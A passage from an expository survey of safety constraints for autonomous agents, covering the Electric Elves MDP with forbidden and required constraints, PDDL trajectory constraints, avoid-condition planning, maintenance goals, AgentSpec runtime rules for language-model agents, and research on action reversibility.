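The group replaced the trees with a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice in which actions have probabilistic outcomes and earn rewards. The model for one meeting has about 2,800 states, which record details including the user's location, the time left before the meeting and whether she has replied. Friday can ask her, wait, delay or cancel the meeting, or announce whether she will attend. The model also includes the probability that she will reply. Replies take five minutes on average at a workstation and an hour on a handheld.

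The reward function penalizes keeping colleagues waiting, interrupting the user, and rescheduling. The rescheduling penalty depends on the number of earlier delays and effectively prevents a fourth delay.

A policy for this model can hand the user a decision, delay the meeting to give her more time, and take the decision back if she doesn't answer. Scerri and colleagues calculated the expected utility of several sequences of these actions in a simplified version of the model.

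| Situation | Decide alone | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then decide | Ask, delay, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in her office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The enormous loss in the second row comes from assuming that the cost of waiting grows exponentially, so its size means little and the ranking is more informative. Asking the user helps a great deal, but only if she is likely to answer. In general, Friday should take a decision back once the expected cost of further waiting exceeds the advantage of the user's judgement over its own.

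When the group raised the penalty for rescheduling, the number of states in which Friday asked the user rose at first and then fell. Friday can safely order a delay itself when the penalty is small and can safely rule one out when it is very large, so it needs the user mainly when the penalty is in between.

### Four types of constraint

Users knew things about themselves that the designers did not, but few could have expressed them as rewards and probabilities. Users also wanted guarantees. In *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, Pynadath and Tambe (2001) responded to Weld and Etzioni's call by adding four types of constraint to the MDP. A user fills in a form to specify the states or actions to which a constraint applies. The 2002 article gives the algorithm in detail.

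| Type | What the policy must guarantee | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden state | It never reaches the state | The meeting is at noon |
| Forbidden action | It never takes the action in that state | Acting without asking when the user is in her office at meeting time |
| Required state | It eventually reaches the state | Colleagues know whether the user is coming |
| Required action | It eventually reaches the state and takes the action there | Asking the user before the meeting |

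Some users forbade their Friday agents to move meetings to lunchtime, but the examples of requirements are invented. "Never" means with probability 0 and "eventually" means with probability 1, so these are hard constraints. The rewards only determine the choice among policies that satisfy them.

### One constraint in one step

Value iteration is the standard way to solve an MDP. It keeps an estimate for each state of the total reward the agent can expect from there, and repeatedly recalculates it from the estimates for the states that could come next. Pynadath and Tambe replace this single number with three entries, ⟨*F*, *N*, *U*⟩. *F* is true if the agent might violate a prohibition, *N* is the set of requirements it is sure to meet, and *U* is the usual expected reward. For action *a* in state *s*, the update is

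For a state *s* and an action *a*, *F* is true if *s* is forbidden, if *a* is forbidden in *s*, or if *F* is true for some possible next state. *N* contains the requirements met by *s* or by taking *a* there, plus those that are in *N* for every possible next state. *U* is the reward for *s* and *a*, plus the average of *U* over the next states, weighted by their probabilities.

The algorithm then picks the best action, preferring any with *F* false to any with *F* true. If two actions have the same value of *F*, it prefers the one that meets more requirements, and it compares *U* only if they tie on that too.

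Suppose a meeting is due at 11:45, the user is missing, and she has forbidden meetings at noon. Friday can delay the meeting by 15 minutes, ask her whether she is coming, or announce that she isn't. In this example, with invented numbers, delaying and asking each carry a penalty of 1. The delay leads to a state worth 9. If Friday asks, there is a 60% chance she says she is on her way, which is worth 9, and a 40% chance she doesn't reply, which is worth 2. The announcement is worth 3. There are no requirements, so *N* is empty throughout.

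| Action | *F* | *U* |
|---|---|---|
| Delay to noon | true | 9 − 1 = 8 |
| Ask | false | 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 2 − 1 = 5.2 |
| Announce that she isn't coming | false | 3 |

Ordinary value iteration would choose the delay. The modified version chooses to ask, because the delay leads to a forbidden state.

Prohibitions also spread backwards. Suppose that after five minutes without a reply, the only remaining action is the forbidden delay to noon. The "no reply" state then gets *F* = true in the same round of updates. In the next round, asking also gets *F* = true because it might lead to that state, so Friday announces at once that the user isn't coming. It would do so even if the chance of no reply were one in a thousand.

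### What the proof guarantees

Scerri and colleagues prove that an agent following the resulting policy from a given state violates no prohibition if and only if *F* is false for that state. The proof groups states by the fewest steps in which the policy could lead to a violation. *F* becomes true first for states that immediately violate a prohibition, then in the next round for states one step away, and so on. It stays false for states from which the policy can never reach a violation.

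They sketch a similar proof for requirements, with one exception. Suppose a user requires that a reply be on record, and Friday can ask repeatedly, with a 60% chance of getting one each time. Friday will almost certainly get a reply eventually, but no fixed number of attempts guarantees it, so the algorithm counts the requirement as unmet.

The guarantee for prohibitions depends on which outcomes are possible in the model, because *F* ignores how likely they are. If the designers misjudge how often users reply, Friday may choose badly, but it won't violate a prohibition for that reason. Omitting a possible outcome is more serious because Friday could then violate a prohibition. For example, the designers assumed that a user who replies is always right, so in the model, a user who asks for a 15-minute delay always arrives by the rescheduled start. If she actually arrives later, Friday could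 violate a rule against leaving her colleagues without her after that time, even though *F* was false.

Ignoring likelihood can also keep a constraint from distinguishing between actions. Suppose the backup command in the disk domain fails silently 1% of the time, and the user forbids any state in which a file is gone and has no copy. Deleting paper.tex after a backup then has *F* = true, so the softbot must verify the copy or free space some other way, which is sensible. But if the model also includes a tiny chance that the disk fails while the softbot waits, *F* is true for every action. The algorithm then treats a one-in-a-million risk of losing the file the same as certain loss, and chooses by the requirements and the expected reward.

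The MDP drops the assumption that outcomes are certain and allows trade-offs among everything the user has not made a constraint. It also represents some changes that the agent doesn't cause, such as the user walking back to her office. As in 1994, someone still has to write the constraints, and the model has to represent correctly what can happen.

Each meeting is a small, separate problem, which also helps keep value iteration feasible. On a whole disk, value iteration would run into the computational problem that worried Weld and Etzioni. If each of 20 files may or may not exist and may or may not be on tape, there are 4²⁰ states, or more than a trillion.

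### Conflicting constraints

An agent can always satisfy its dont-disturb constraints by doing nothing, but doing nothing can violate the Electric Elves constraints, because they specify what must or must not happen regardless of the starting state, and time passes while the agent waits.

Suppose a user requires Friday to ask her before every meeting and forbids it from interrupting her while she is teaching. If a class runs right up to a meeting, no policy can satisfy both. The published ordering puts prohibitions first, so Friday doesn't ask her. A designer can reverse the ordering, but the new ordering would apply to every conflict between a prohibition and a requirement. The algorithm doesn't record which prohibition an action might violate because it counts all violations as equally bad, so forbidding a noon meeting has the same weight as forbidding the cancellation of a meeting with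 the director.

The computation reveals the conflict before Friday acts, so it can warn the user if *F* is true or *N* lacks a requirement. But she gets no warning if her constraints are compatible and leave Friday only poor options, as in the example where it had to announce her absence.

Another difficulty arises when Friday is already in a forbidden state. If a colleague books a meeting for noon, *F* is true for every action Friday could take in that state, including moving the meeting to one o'clock, so the rule against noon meetings gives Friday no reason to move it.

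### Seven months of use

Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Fridays usually made at least half of the delays without asking the user. The group also held seven auctions to choose presenters, in which Fridays bid on behalf of their users. One winning bid described the user as willing but not capable. The software picked the winner in five of the auctions, and a person picked the winner in the other two.

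None of the four serious errors recurred after the MDP replaced the decision trees. The remaining mistakes were mostly minor, such as asking a user a few minutes too early. This is encouraging, but the researchers, including Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, were testing the system on themselves. They also attribute the improvement to how the MDP scored actions, with a large penalty for a wrongful cancellation and a better score for one long delay than for many short ones. The record therefore doesn't show how much harm the users' constraints prevented.

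The group measured how the constraints affected computation. It merged all users' constraints into a set of ten and added them to the model for one meeting. The constraints eliminated 1,180 of the 2,760 states and cut the time needed to find a policy by 28%. In an enlarged model with 4,400 states, they cut the time by 53%. They save time because value iteration normally updates every state, including those the constraints rule out in advance.

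No user supplied ten or more constraints, so most choices still depended on the rewards. The rewards also left out some of the agents' effects on users. For example, some users began arriving a minute or two early for meetings in case their Friday agent decided they were late and announced a delay.

### Checking a plan again after learning

The first version of Friday learned new rules and used them without checking whether they allowed something its user would never accept. Gordon (2000), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, proposed such a check, also in response to Weld and Etzioni. Designers verify an agent's plan before the agent starts work, and one of the agents verifies the plan again whenever learning changes it.

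The plan is a finite-state automaton, a diagram of states joined by arrows that show which actions lead from one state to another. The automaton represents every sequence of actions the agent may take, and a property holds if it is true of all of them. A program called a model checker searches all the reachable states and either confirms the property or returns a counterexample. The search always ends because the automaton is finite, but it may take too long to be useful, as Weld and Etzioni feared such proofs would.

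Gordon considers two classes of property. An Invariance property, such as "never delete a user's file", forbids an action, or a combination of actions by several agents, at every step. A Response property, much like a restore constraint, requires that one action eventually follow another, such as a compress after every uncompress. The tape rule belongs to neither class because it requires a backup before each deletion.

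Her main example has two planetary rovers and a lander. One rover collects samples and hands them to the other, which delivers them to the lander. The Invariance property is that the second rover must never deliver while the lander is transmitting to Earth. The Response property is that whenever the first rover delivers, the lander must eventually receive. The individual plans have two, two and three states, so the checker has to consider up to 12 combinations. This number grows exponentially with the number of agents, so frequent checking takes a lot of computation.

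Some kinds of learning don't require checking the plan again. For example, if the lander's transmitter breaks, the lander can delete the transmit action from its plan. The old plan already allowed every sequence that the new one allows, so any property that was true of all the old sequences is still true. The same applies to a softbot whose plan permits rm only after backup. If the backup action is deleted, the softbot can no longer reach the state in which rm is allowed, so the plan is still safe, though it may be useless.

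A change that permits new sequences can break a property. For example, if learning lets the second rover deliver in a state where it could not before, it might deliver while the lander is transmitting. For changes without a general guarantee, Gordon developed incremental algorithms that recheck only part of the plan. In her tests, one of them was up to half a billion times faster than standard verification. If the check fails, the agent has to try another change or repair the plan. Gordon left repair methods to future work.

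Her properties concern which actions the agents take and in what order, not whether the actions succeed. A softbot could follow a rule to run backup before rm and still lose the file if the tape fails silently. A forbidden state in the Electric Elves model could cover that case if the designers had included tape failure among the possible outcomes.

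## Constraints on every state a plan passes through

The constraints described so far each worked, if at all, only in the program built for them. In 1998 a committee that included Daniel Weld put a similar constraint into PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. PDDL is the standard notation for planning problems and lets researchers run different planners on the same problem. The committee wrote it for a planning competition and based it on the language of UCPOP, the Washington planner.

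The *PDDL* manual (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998) gives the language an optional field for safety constraints. Its example is a softbot that must not delete files that have no backup on tape. It also repeats Weld and Etzioni's example of the .plan file that is already readable at the start, and refers readers to their paper.

The manual defines these constraints inconsistently. It first says they are goals that must hold "throughout the planning process", which would make them as strict as dont-disturb. It then allows a plan to violate one temporarily, as long as the condition is true again at the end, which is closer to restore. The inconsistency makes no difference for the tape rule in the disk domain, because no action can bring back a file that has no copy. It matters for privacy, because a softbot could make a private file readable to everyone for an hour and then protect it again.

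According to *PDDL papers*, the ICAPS planning conference's history of the language, Fahiem Bacchus left out safety constraints when he defined a smaller version for the 2000 competition. He also dropped many other features that nobody had used in the competition, and all later versions build on his. Some of those features, such as numerical fluents, returned within a few years. *BNF Grammar of PDDL3.0*, by Gerevini, Haslum and colleagues, has no safety field but has a new field for constraints.

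### The operators of PDDL3

PDDL3 appeared in time for the 2006 competition. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) defines trajectory constraints, which are conditions on the whole sequence of states *S*₀, …, *S*ₙ that a plan passes through. In the table, *p* and *q* are ordinary conditions on a single state.

| Constraint | When a plan satisfies it |
|---|---|
| always *p* | *p* is true in every state, including *S*₀ |
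| sometime *p* | *p* is true in at least one state |
| at-most-once *p* | *p* is true during at most one unbroken run of states |
| sometime-before *p* *q* | whenever *p* is true in a state, *q* was true in some earlier state |
| at end *p* | *p* is true in *S*ₙ |

The operators come from linear temporal logic, which usually describes endless sequences. Plans end, which changes the meaning of some formulas. For example, "always sometime *p*" means that *p* is true in infinitely many states if the sequence is endless, but only that *p* is true in the last state if the sequence is finite, because no state comes after it. PDDL3 does not allow these operators to be nested, but "at end *p*" has the same effect.

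Most constraints belong to a particular problem, but Gerevini and Long also allow them in the domain description, for "safety conditions" and operating rules that every plan must respect even though no physical law enforces them.

The tape rule has two natural translations, each of which applies to every file *f*:

always (on-tape(*f*) or exists(*f*))

sometime-before (not exists(*f*)) (on-tape(*f*))

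The first version requires a copy to exist somewhere at all times. The second requires a tape copy to have existed before the file disappears. They allow different plans if the domain also has an action erase(*f*), which removes a copy from tape, and an action archive(*f*), which copies a file to tape and deletes it from disk in one step.

| Plan | always | sometime-before |
|---|---|---|
| rm(paper.tex) | violated | violated |
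| backup(paper.tex), rm(paper.tex) | satisfied | satisfied |
| backup(paper.tex), rm(paper.tex), erase(paper.tex) | violated | satisfied |
| archive(paper.tex) | satisfied | violated |

Constraining the order of events is a poor substitute for specifying what must be true. The version with sometime-before allows the plan that destroys the paper, because a copy once existed. It also forbids the harmless archive command, because the tape copy appears at the same moment as the file disappears, not earlier.

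### One file already lost

The always constraint is stricter than dont-disturb about the initial state. Suppose the disk domain has a fourth file, draft.old, which the user has already deleted without making a copy. The tape rule is false for draft.old in *S*₀, so every plan violates the always constraint, even the empty plan, and the problem has no solution. Under dont-disturb, the planner ignores draft.old and still protects the other three files.

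The sometime-before version fails even more easily. If a file is off the disk at the start, there is no earlier state in which it could have been on tape, so no plan can satisfy the constraint, even if the tape holds a copy.

A PDDL author can get the behaviour of dont-disturb by adding a fluent protected(*f*) that no action changes. Before planning, a program makes it true for exactly those files that satisfy the tape rule in the initial state. The constraint becomes

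always (not protected(*f*) or on-tape(*f*) or exists(*f*)).

This is equivalent to Weld and Etzioni's formula, because it checks only the instances that were true at the start. The program has to set the fluent again before each new command, or files the user has saved in the meantime will be unprotected.

### Preferences

An author can also mark a PDDL3 constraint as a preference, which a plan may violate for a penalty. A plan is valid if it satisfies all the hard constraints and goals. The planner compares valid plans by a weighted sum of how many times each plan violates each preference.

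This allows the trade-offs that dont-disturb excludes. Suppose an experiment will fail unless the softbot frees some space, and nothing on the disk has a backup. The user makes *space* a preference with a weight of 500. She gives a weight of 20 to keeping a core dump and 10,000 to keeping her thesis. The penalty is then 20 for deleting the core dump, 500 for doing nothing and 10,000 for deleting the thesis, so the best plan deletes the core dump. If the thesis were the only file the softbot could delete, the best plan would be to do nothing. But the user has to choose the weights, and finding the best plan is harder than finding a valid one.

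How the author groups files into preferences also matters. Gerevini and Long give the example of a wish that all tourists visit Paris. If the author writes it as one preference, it counts as violated once, however many tourists miss the city, whereas with a separate preference for each tourist, every absence counts. A single preference covering the whole disk would be dangerous, because after the first loss the planner could delete every other file without further penalty.

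A preference in PDDL3 is also either satisfied or violated. A plan that exposes a private file for one step receives the same penalty as one that leaves it exposed for a hundred.

Few authors seem to use PDDL's constraints. Planning.wiki, a reference site for the language, rates support for them as medium and their usage as low.

### Three ways to enforce a constraint

A planner that searches forward from the initial state can enforce an always constraint by pruning, or discarding, every state that violates it. This works because the planner can check the condition one state at a time.

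The sometime-before constraint requires memory, because the current state does not show whether a file was ever on tape. The planner can translate the constraint into an automaton, a small diagram whose current location summarises what has happened so far, and track that location alongside the state. For paper.tex, the automaton has three locations, "no copy yet", "copy seen" and "violated", and it begins in "no copy yet". From there, it moves to "violated" if it reads a state in which the file is gone, and to "copy seen" if it reads a state in which the file is both on disk and on tape. It never leaves "violated" or "copy seen". For the plan backup(paper.tex), rm(paper.tex), the automaton stays in "no copy yet" after reading the initial state, moves to "copy seen" after the backup, and remains there after the deletion.

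The remaining method is compilation, which rewrites the problem so that an ordinary planner finds only plans that satisfy the constraint. The simplest compilation adds the condition to the preconditions of every action and to the goal. If the planner then tries rm(paper.tex) with no backup, no further action is executable and the goal is false, so the planner has to backtrack. A compilation can also encode the automaton as extra fluents and actions.

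Compilation can make the problem much larger. For three files, the tape rule has three clauses joined by "and", each with two alternatives. Many planners rewrite a precondition as a list of complete alternatives, and for this rule the list has 2³, or eight, entries. For 20 files it has more than a million, and the simplest compilation repeats the list for every action.

### States from which a violation is unavoidable

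Pruning can waste search because the planner detects a violation only when it reaches one. Suppose the user wants paper.tex off the disk, and the tape has room for one more file. If the planner backs up data.csv first, the tape is full and paper.tex has no copy. The plan has not yet violated the tape rule, but it can no longer reach the goal without doing so. A planner that only prunes may try every combination of compressing, deleting and retrieving the other files before it abandons this branch.

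Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, developed ways to recognise such states early. An avoid condition is a formula that must stay false in every state of the plan, including the first. Their main method extends traps, which Lipovetzky, Muise and Geffner had used in *Traps, invariants, and dead-ends* (2016). An ordinary trap is a set of states that contains no goal state and that no action leaves. Steinmetz and colleagues also allow a trap to contain goal states that satisfy the avoid condition, and allow an action to leave the trap if it starts or ends in a state that satisfies the condition.

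In the example, the states in which the tape is full and paper.tex is not on it form such a trap. No action in the disk domain makes room on the tape, so the softbot can never copy paper.tex to it. The softbot can reach the goal only by deleting the file, which makes the avoid condition true. Once the planner has this two-fact description of the trap, it can discard every state that matches it.

The planner can find traps before it starts to search. It lists all combinations of, say, two facts, and removes any combination from which the agent could reach the goal or escape without a violation. It repeats this until it can remove no more. The work grows exponentially with the number of facts in a combination, and combinations of four or more often required too much computation in the experiments.

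The planner can also learn traps while it searches. When it has explored a group of states and found that every way out leads to a state it has already ruled out, it looks for a general description of the group. It starts with a single fact from each state and adds more only as needed to keep the description a trap. This description usually covers states the search has not visited yet.

Another method, abstraction, merges states into groups and searches the much smaller graph of groups. The planner can discard a whole group if every route from it to the goal passes through a group whose states all violate the rule.

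Steinmetz and colleagues tested these methods on 573 tasks that had a permissible plan and 290 that had none, limiting each run to 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory. Some tasks came from existing benchmarks with avoid conditions hidden in their action descriptions. Others were transport problems with rules against using certain combinations of roads. The table shows how many tasks each method completed.

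| Method | Any plan found (of 573) | Cheapest plan found (of 573) | Proved to have no plan (of 290) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation into preconditions | 43 | 34 | 37 |
| Compilation of an automaton | 93 | 110 | 40 |
| Pruning alone | 271 | 192 | 83 |
| Pruning with two-fact traps and learned traps | 279 | 198 | 139 |

Pruning alone did far better than either compilation, mainly because the compilations produced very large formulas. Traps added little on the solvable tasks. In three of the ten domains, they could not have helped with the avoid condition, because a violation could always be avoided until it happened.

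The gain was much larger on the unsolvable tasks. However, Steinmetz and colleagues had made most of these unsolvable by adding avoid conditions until no plan remained, which favours methods that reason about such conditions. The result is relevant to when a softbot can refuse a request. Weld and Etzioni's planner could report only that it had found no safe plan, but in a finite domain a planner with traps can sometimes prove that none exists. The planner with traps still failed to prove this within the limits for more than half of the unsolvable tasks.

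### Maintenance goals in a changing world

The planners in these experiments assume that only the agent changes the world. In a shared directory, another user can break an always constraint at any time, and the plan then fails however carefully the agent acts. A maintenance goal, a goal to keep a condition true, needs a definition that allows for changes made by others.

*Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) distinguishes reactive maintenance goals from proactive ones with the example of a robot on Mars that must keep its fuel above a certain level. A robot with a reactive goal refuels after the level has dropped too low, while one with a proactive goal avoids situations in which that would happen. A reactive goal makes sense only if the robot can still reach fuel after the level has dropped.

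Reactive goals are also hard to define. Baral, Eiter and colleagues, in *Maintenance Goals of Agents in a Dynamic Environment*, consider a customer service agent whose job is to keep an inbox empty. "Always empty" is too strong, because new messages will arrive. "Always eventually empty" is also too strong, because customers could send messages faster than any agent can answer them. A diligent agent would then fail the test just as an idle one would, because the result depends only on the sequence of states, not on who caused each change.

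Their solution is k-maintainability, which Nakamura, Baral and Bjäreland had introduced in *Maintainability* (2000). A policy *k*-maintains a condition if, from every state that the policy and outside events can together bring about, the policy takes at most *k* steps to reach a state where the condition is true, provided nothing interferes during those steps. If something does interfere, the count starts again from the new state.

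In one of their examples, an agent resembling a softbot clears an FTP upload area. Outsiders add files to the area, and the agent moves them one at a time to a work area, where it processes and removes them. Each area can hold three files, and the goal is to keep the upload area empty. In the worst case, both areas are full. The agent then needs three steps to process the files in the work area and three more to move the uploads there, so the goal is 6-maintainable.

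The agent cannot guarantee more than this. Suppose the upload area holds one file and the work area holds two. An outsider uploads another file, and the agent moves one file to the work area and processes one. The upload area again holds one file and the work area two, so if this cycle repeats, the upload area is never empty. The agent can still ensure that the upload area repeatedly returns to at most two files. When the upload area is full, nobody can add to it until the agent has moved something.

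If nobody can reverse a harm, no policy can maintain the condition that forbids it, for any *k*. If Sam deletes the only copy of data.csv, no policy can make the tape rule true for that file again. But a softbot can maintain the condition that every file on the disk has a copy on tape. If users can save at most ten new files before the disk is full, and the softbot copies one file per step, ten undisturbed steps are enough, though Sam can still delete a file before the softbot copies it.

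The definition also allows the agent itself to leave *E*, because the policy only has to reach *E* within *k* steps and does not have to stay there. A softbot that alternately compresses and uncompresses data.csv forever would 1-maintain the condition that the file is compressed. To prevent this, a designer has to combine the maintenance goal with a constraint on the agent's own actions, such as dont-disturb.

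Baral and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a *k*-maintaining policy, or shows that there is none, in time polynomial in the number of states. When fluents describe the states, as in STRIPS, this takes exponential time in the worst case. In *Reactive Maintenance Policies over Equalized States in Dynamic Environments*, Saribatur, Baral and Eiter use the notion of maintenance to check policies that have already been written.

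*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes invariant goals, which an agent must satisfy continuously, from transient goals, which guide it towards a target. It notes that invariant goals prevent bad outcomes but do not ensure progress.

### Rules that check a language model's actions

All these methods need a model of how each action can change the world. An agent built on a large language model usually has no such model. The language model proposes a command, a program runs it, and the language model reads the output and proposes the next command. A designer can still check each command just before it runs.

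*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for such checks. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to her son Bob. The rule is triggered when the agent is about to make a transfer. If the recipient is not a verified family member, the agent has to ask the user to confirm. The payment to her son goes through without interruption, but the agent has to ask before paying a new colleague who is also called Bob.

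The program can respond in four ways: stop the action, ask the user to inspect it, tell the language model to examine its own decision, or run some other action that the rule specifies. Stopping the action resembles refusal in Weld and Etzioni's planner. Running another action, such as making a backup before a deletion, could serve as evasion.

For agents that run code, Wang and colleagues give the example of a condition that is true if a command is destructive, such as rm. Like any list of dangerous commands, it would interrupt harmless deletions and miss unlisted destructive commands. A developer could instead write a condition that checks for a copy on tape, since conditions are programs, but the rule language does not supply this knowledge.

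Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules in three settings. The rules stopped more than 90% of unsafe executions in a benchmark of risky code covering 25 types of vulnerability. They also eliminated all hazardous actions in ten categories of household-robot tasks, and all violations in a set of driving scenarios where an autonomous car would otherwise have broken traffic law. The checks took milliseconds. These results are good, but they concern kinds of danger the benchmarks had already catalogued, so they mainly show that the program reliably enforces a rule once somebody has written it.

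A check on the next command also cannot detect that the command will leave the agent unable to finish its task. If an agent fills the last space on the tape with data.csv, a rule about deletion does not apply. The rule stops the agent only later, when it tries to delete paper.tex without a backup. The file survives, but the agent cannot finish the task. A planner that looked ahead would have backed up paper.tex first.

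Wang and colleagues also asked OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, to write the rules, which a user could then review.

| Setting | Result with rules written by o1 |
|---|---|
| Household robots | 95.56% precision, 70.96% recall |
| Risky code | 87.26% identified |
| Driving | violations prevented in 5 of 8 scenarios |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that were hazardous, and recall is the share of hazardous cases that the rules flagged. The generated rules therefore raised few false alarms but missed about 29% of the hazards for household robots. Newer models may write better rules, but reviewing them would still be difficult. A user can spot an overly strict rule by reading the list, but to notice a missing rule she has to think of the danger herself.

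## Irreversible actions and dead ends

A rule against destructive commands covers only the commands that somebody thought of. A program with a description of every action can instead work out which ones the agent could not undo. Weld and Etzioni used this idea informally when they observed that most actions have inverses. Planning researchers have since defined reversibility precisely and found that deciding whether an action is reversible can be as hard as planning itself.

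*Undoing the effects of action sequences* (Eiter, Erdem and Faber, 2008) studies how an agent that has executed some actions can return to the state it was in before them. An agent that can solve this problem in advance knows which action sequences it could undo and which are "committed choices".

### One undo sequence or several

As before, δ(*s*, *a*) is the state that results from executing action *a* in state *s*. Similarly, δ(*s*, π) is the state that results from executing a whole sequence π. An action *a* is reversible in a set of states *S* if

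for every *s* in *S* where the agent can execute *a*, there is a sequence π such that δ(δ(*s*, *a*), π) = *s*.

The undo sequence may differ from state to state. The action is uniformly reversible in *S* if one sequence works for all of them:

there is a sequence π such that, for every *s* in *S* where the agent can execute *a*, δ(δ(*s*, *a*), π) = *s*.

In the disk domain, whether the agent can undo rm(paper.tex) depends on the state in which it runs the command.

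| State before rm(paper.tex) | Undo sequence |
|---|---|
| No copy of paper.tex on tape | none |
| Copy on tape, *space* false | retrieve(paper.tex) |
| Copy on tape, data.csv compressed, *space* true | uncompress(data.csv), retrieve(paper.tex), compress(data.csv) |

The sequence in the last row is longer because retrieving a file makes *space* false, so the agent has to compress something afterwards to make it true again. Since data.csv is already compressed, the agent must uncompress it first.

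The deletion is uniformly reversible in the states the second row describes, because retrieve(paper.tex) works whatever has happened to the other files. It is not uniformly reversible across the last two rows. If data.csv is compressed in both cases, the deletion leads to the same state from either, with the paper gone and *space* true. No single sequence of actions can lead from there back to two different states, so the agent has to remember which one it came from. Eiter, Erdem and Faber point out in *On Reversing Actions* that reversal differs from ordinary planning because the state the agent has to reach is in general unknown.

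The command backup(paper.tex) is irreversible if there is no copy on tape yet, because no action in the disk domain removes a file from tape. If there is already a copy, the command changes nothing, so the empty action sequence undoes it.

Chrpa, Faber and Morak (2021), in *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility*, study the strictest case, in which a single sequence of actions undoes the action in every state where the agent can execute it. They show that both the action's effects and the sequence that undoes it can involve only fluents in the action's precondition. No action in the disk domain qualifies. For example, rm makes *space* true but has no precondition on *space*, so afterwards the agent cannot tell whether it was already true.

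Planning benchmarks commonly include actions that can always be reversed, such as loading a package onto a truck. Driving a truck from A to B along a one-way road can also always be reversed if other roads lead from B to C and from C back to A. But if a truck can enter only a free location, that route reverses the drive only in states where C is free.

### Searching for an undo sequence

Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning*, brought earlier definitions into one framework and proposed algorithms for finding undo sequences. Chrpa and colleagues adapted one that also finds the condition under which its sequence works. It keeps two lists. "Before" contains what must have been true when the agent took the action, and "now" contains what is known at the current point in the undo sequence. For rm(paper.tex), it can run as follows:

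1. "Before" starts with the precondition, that paper.tex exists. "Now" starts with the effects, that paper.tex is gone and *space* is true.
2. The algorithm picks an action whose precondition does not contradict "now". It cannot pick backup(paper.tex), which needs the file, so it picks retrieve(paper.tex).
3. The retrieval needs a tape copy, which "now" does not mention. Since the deletion did not touch the tape, the copy must have been there already, so the algorithm adds it to "before".
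4. After the retrieval, "now" contains three facts: paper.tex exists, it is on tape, and *space* is false.
5. Everything in "before" is also in "now", so the algorithm stops. It returns the sequence retrieve(paper.tex), with the three facts in "now" as the condition.

This condition is the second row of the table. If the algorithm picks uncompress(data.csv) in step 2 instead, it can then find the sequence in the last row. A working program has to try such alternatives, and there may be very many of them.

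The condition is useful to a softbot because it specifies what must be true before a deletion is safe to try. The algorithm derived the need for a tape copy from the descriptions of rm and retrieve, so nobody had to write a rule for it.

### How hard the question is

In general, deciding whether an action is reversible is PSPACE-complete, as is deciding whether a planning problem has a solution. Programs can solve such problems with a modest amount of memory, but every known method may take exponential time in the worst case.

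Testing whether an action is reversible is at least as hard as planning. This can be shown by adding an artificial state and two new actions to any planning problem. One action leads from the artificial state to the problem's initial state, and the other leads from any goal state back to the artificial state. To undo the first action, the agent has to get from the initial state to a goal state, which means solving the original problem. A fast test for reversibility would therefore also be a fast test for whether a plan exists.

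Morak and colleagues show that testing whether an action is reversible is harder than planning, even when undo sequences and plans may grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. A planner needs to find only one sequence from one initial state, whereas a reversibility test has to cover every state in which the agent might act.

These results concern the worst case. The strictest kind of reversibility is often much easier to check, because the search only has to cover the fluents in the action's precondition. If the precondition mentions three fluents, there are at most eight combinations to consider, however many files are on the disk.

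A designer would also prefer to check the command rm(*f*) once, instead of once for every file. *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2026) studies this version of the problem, in which actions have parameters such as *f*. If the designer may use any sentence of first-order logic to describe the relevant states, no algorithm can always decide whether an action is reversible. With a fixed set of objects the problem becomes decidable, but solving it may need exponential memory. The strictest kind of reversibility is again the exception, because testing the action on one set of distinct objects gives the answer for every other such set. A designer who has checked that unloading undoes loading for one package and truck need not check the others.

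### A state that is at least as good

In *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* (2016), Daum, Torralba and colleagues built an undoability checker on existing planners. A contingent plan can include observations and branch on their results. This suits reversal because the undo sequence may have to depend on facts that the action did not affect.

Their program starts a planner from the state after the action, without specifying exactly which state came before. For each untouched fluent, it adds a record of the earlier value and a marker that shows whether the present value matches. Every marker starts on, and goes off if the undo plan changes its fluent, until the plan restores the earlier value. The plan must restore the action's precondition and end with every marker on. For fluents the action overwrote without checking, such as *space*, the program creates a separate planning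 task for each possible earlier value.

Suppose *space* was false before rm(paper.tex). The natural undo plan is to look for a tape copy and retrieve it. This fails if there is no copy, so the deletion is not always undoable. To find out when it is, Daum and colleagues add a heavily penalized "give up" action, which lets the planner complete a plan that works in only some cases. Here the plan would be to retrieve the file if there is a copy and give up otherwise. Their planner found partial undo plans in five benchmark domains. Most of these plans, like this one, had a single observation that determined whether they succeeded or gave up.

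An agent often doesn't need to return to exactly the same state. In a benchmark about watching a film, rewinding the tape makes "movie rewound" permanently true. The only other relevant thing it changes is a counter, which the agent can set back to zero. Daum and colleagues call an action rectifiable if the agent can always make everything that was true before true again, even if additional facts are now true as well. When no goal or precondition requires a fact to be false, the resulting state is at least as good as the original for reaching any goal. The action backup(paper.tex) is rectifiable without any further action because it only adds a copy.

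They tested rectifiability on problems from 35 domains used in planning competitions between 1998 and 2014. A quick test first set aside every action that one other action could rectify. The contingent planner then had ten minutes for each remaining task.

| Result | Domains |
|---|---|
| The quick test covers every action | 9 |
| The planner finds further undo plans | 4 |
| The planner proves that many actions are not rectifiable | 17 |
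| Little or no gain over the quick test | 4 |
| Tasks too large for the planner to read | 1 |

Most of the undo plans took less than a second to find. The exceptions came from a satellite domain, where switching an instrument back on spoils its calibration. The undo plan has to turn the satellite towards a calibration target, and the actions required depend on where the satellite was pointing. That plan has 20 ordinary actions and six observations, and took the planner over four minutes to find.

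A negative answer needs some care because the checker may consider impossible states. In one domain, it classified many actions as not rectifiable, even though the agent can undo them all in every state it can reach.

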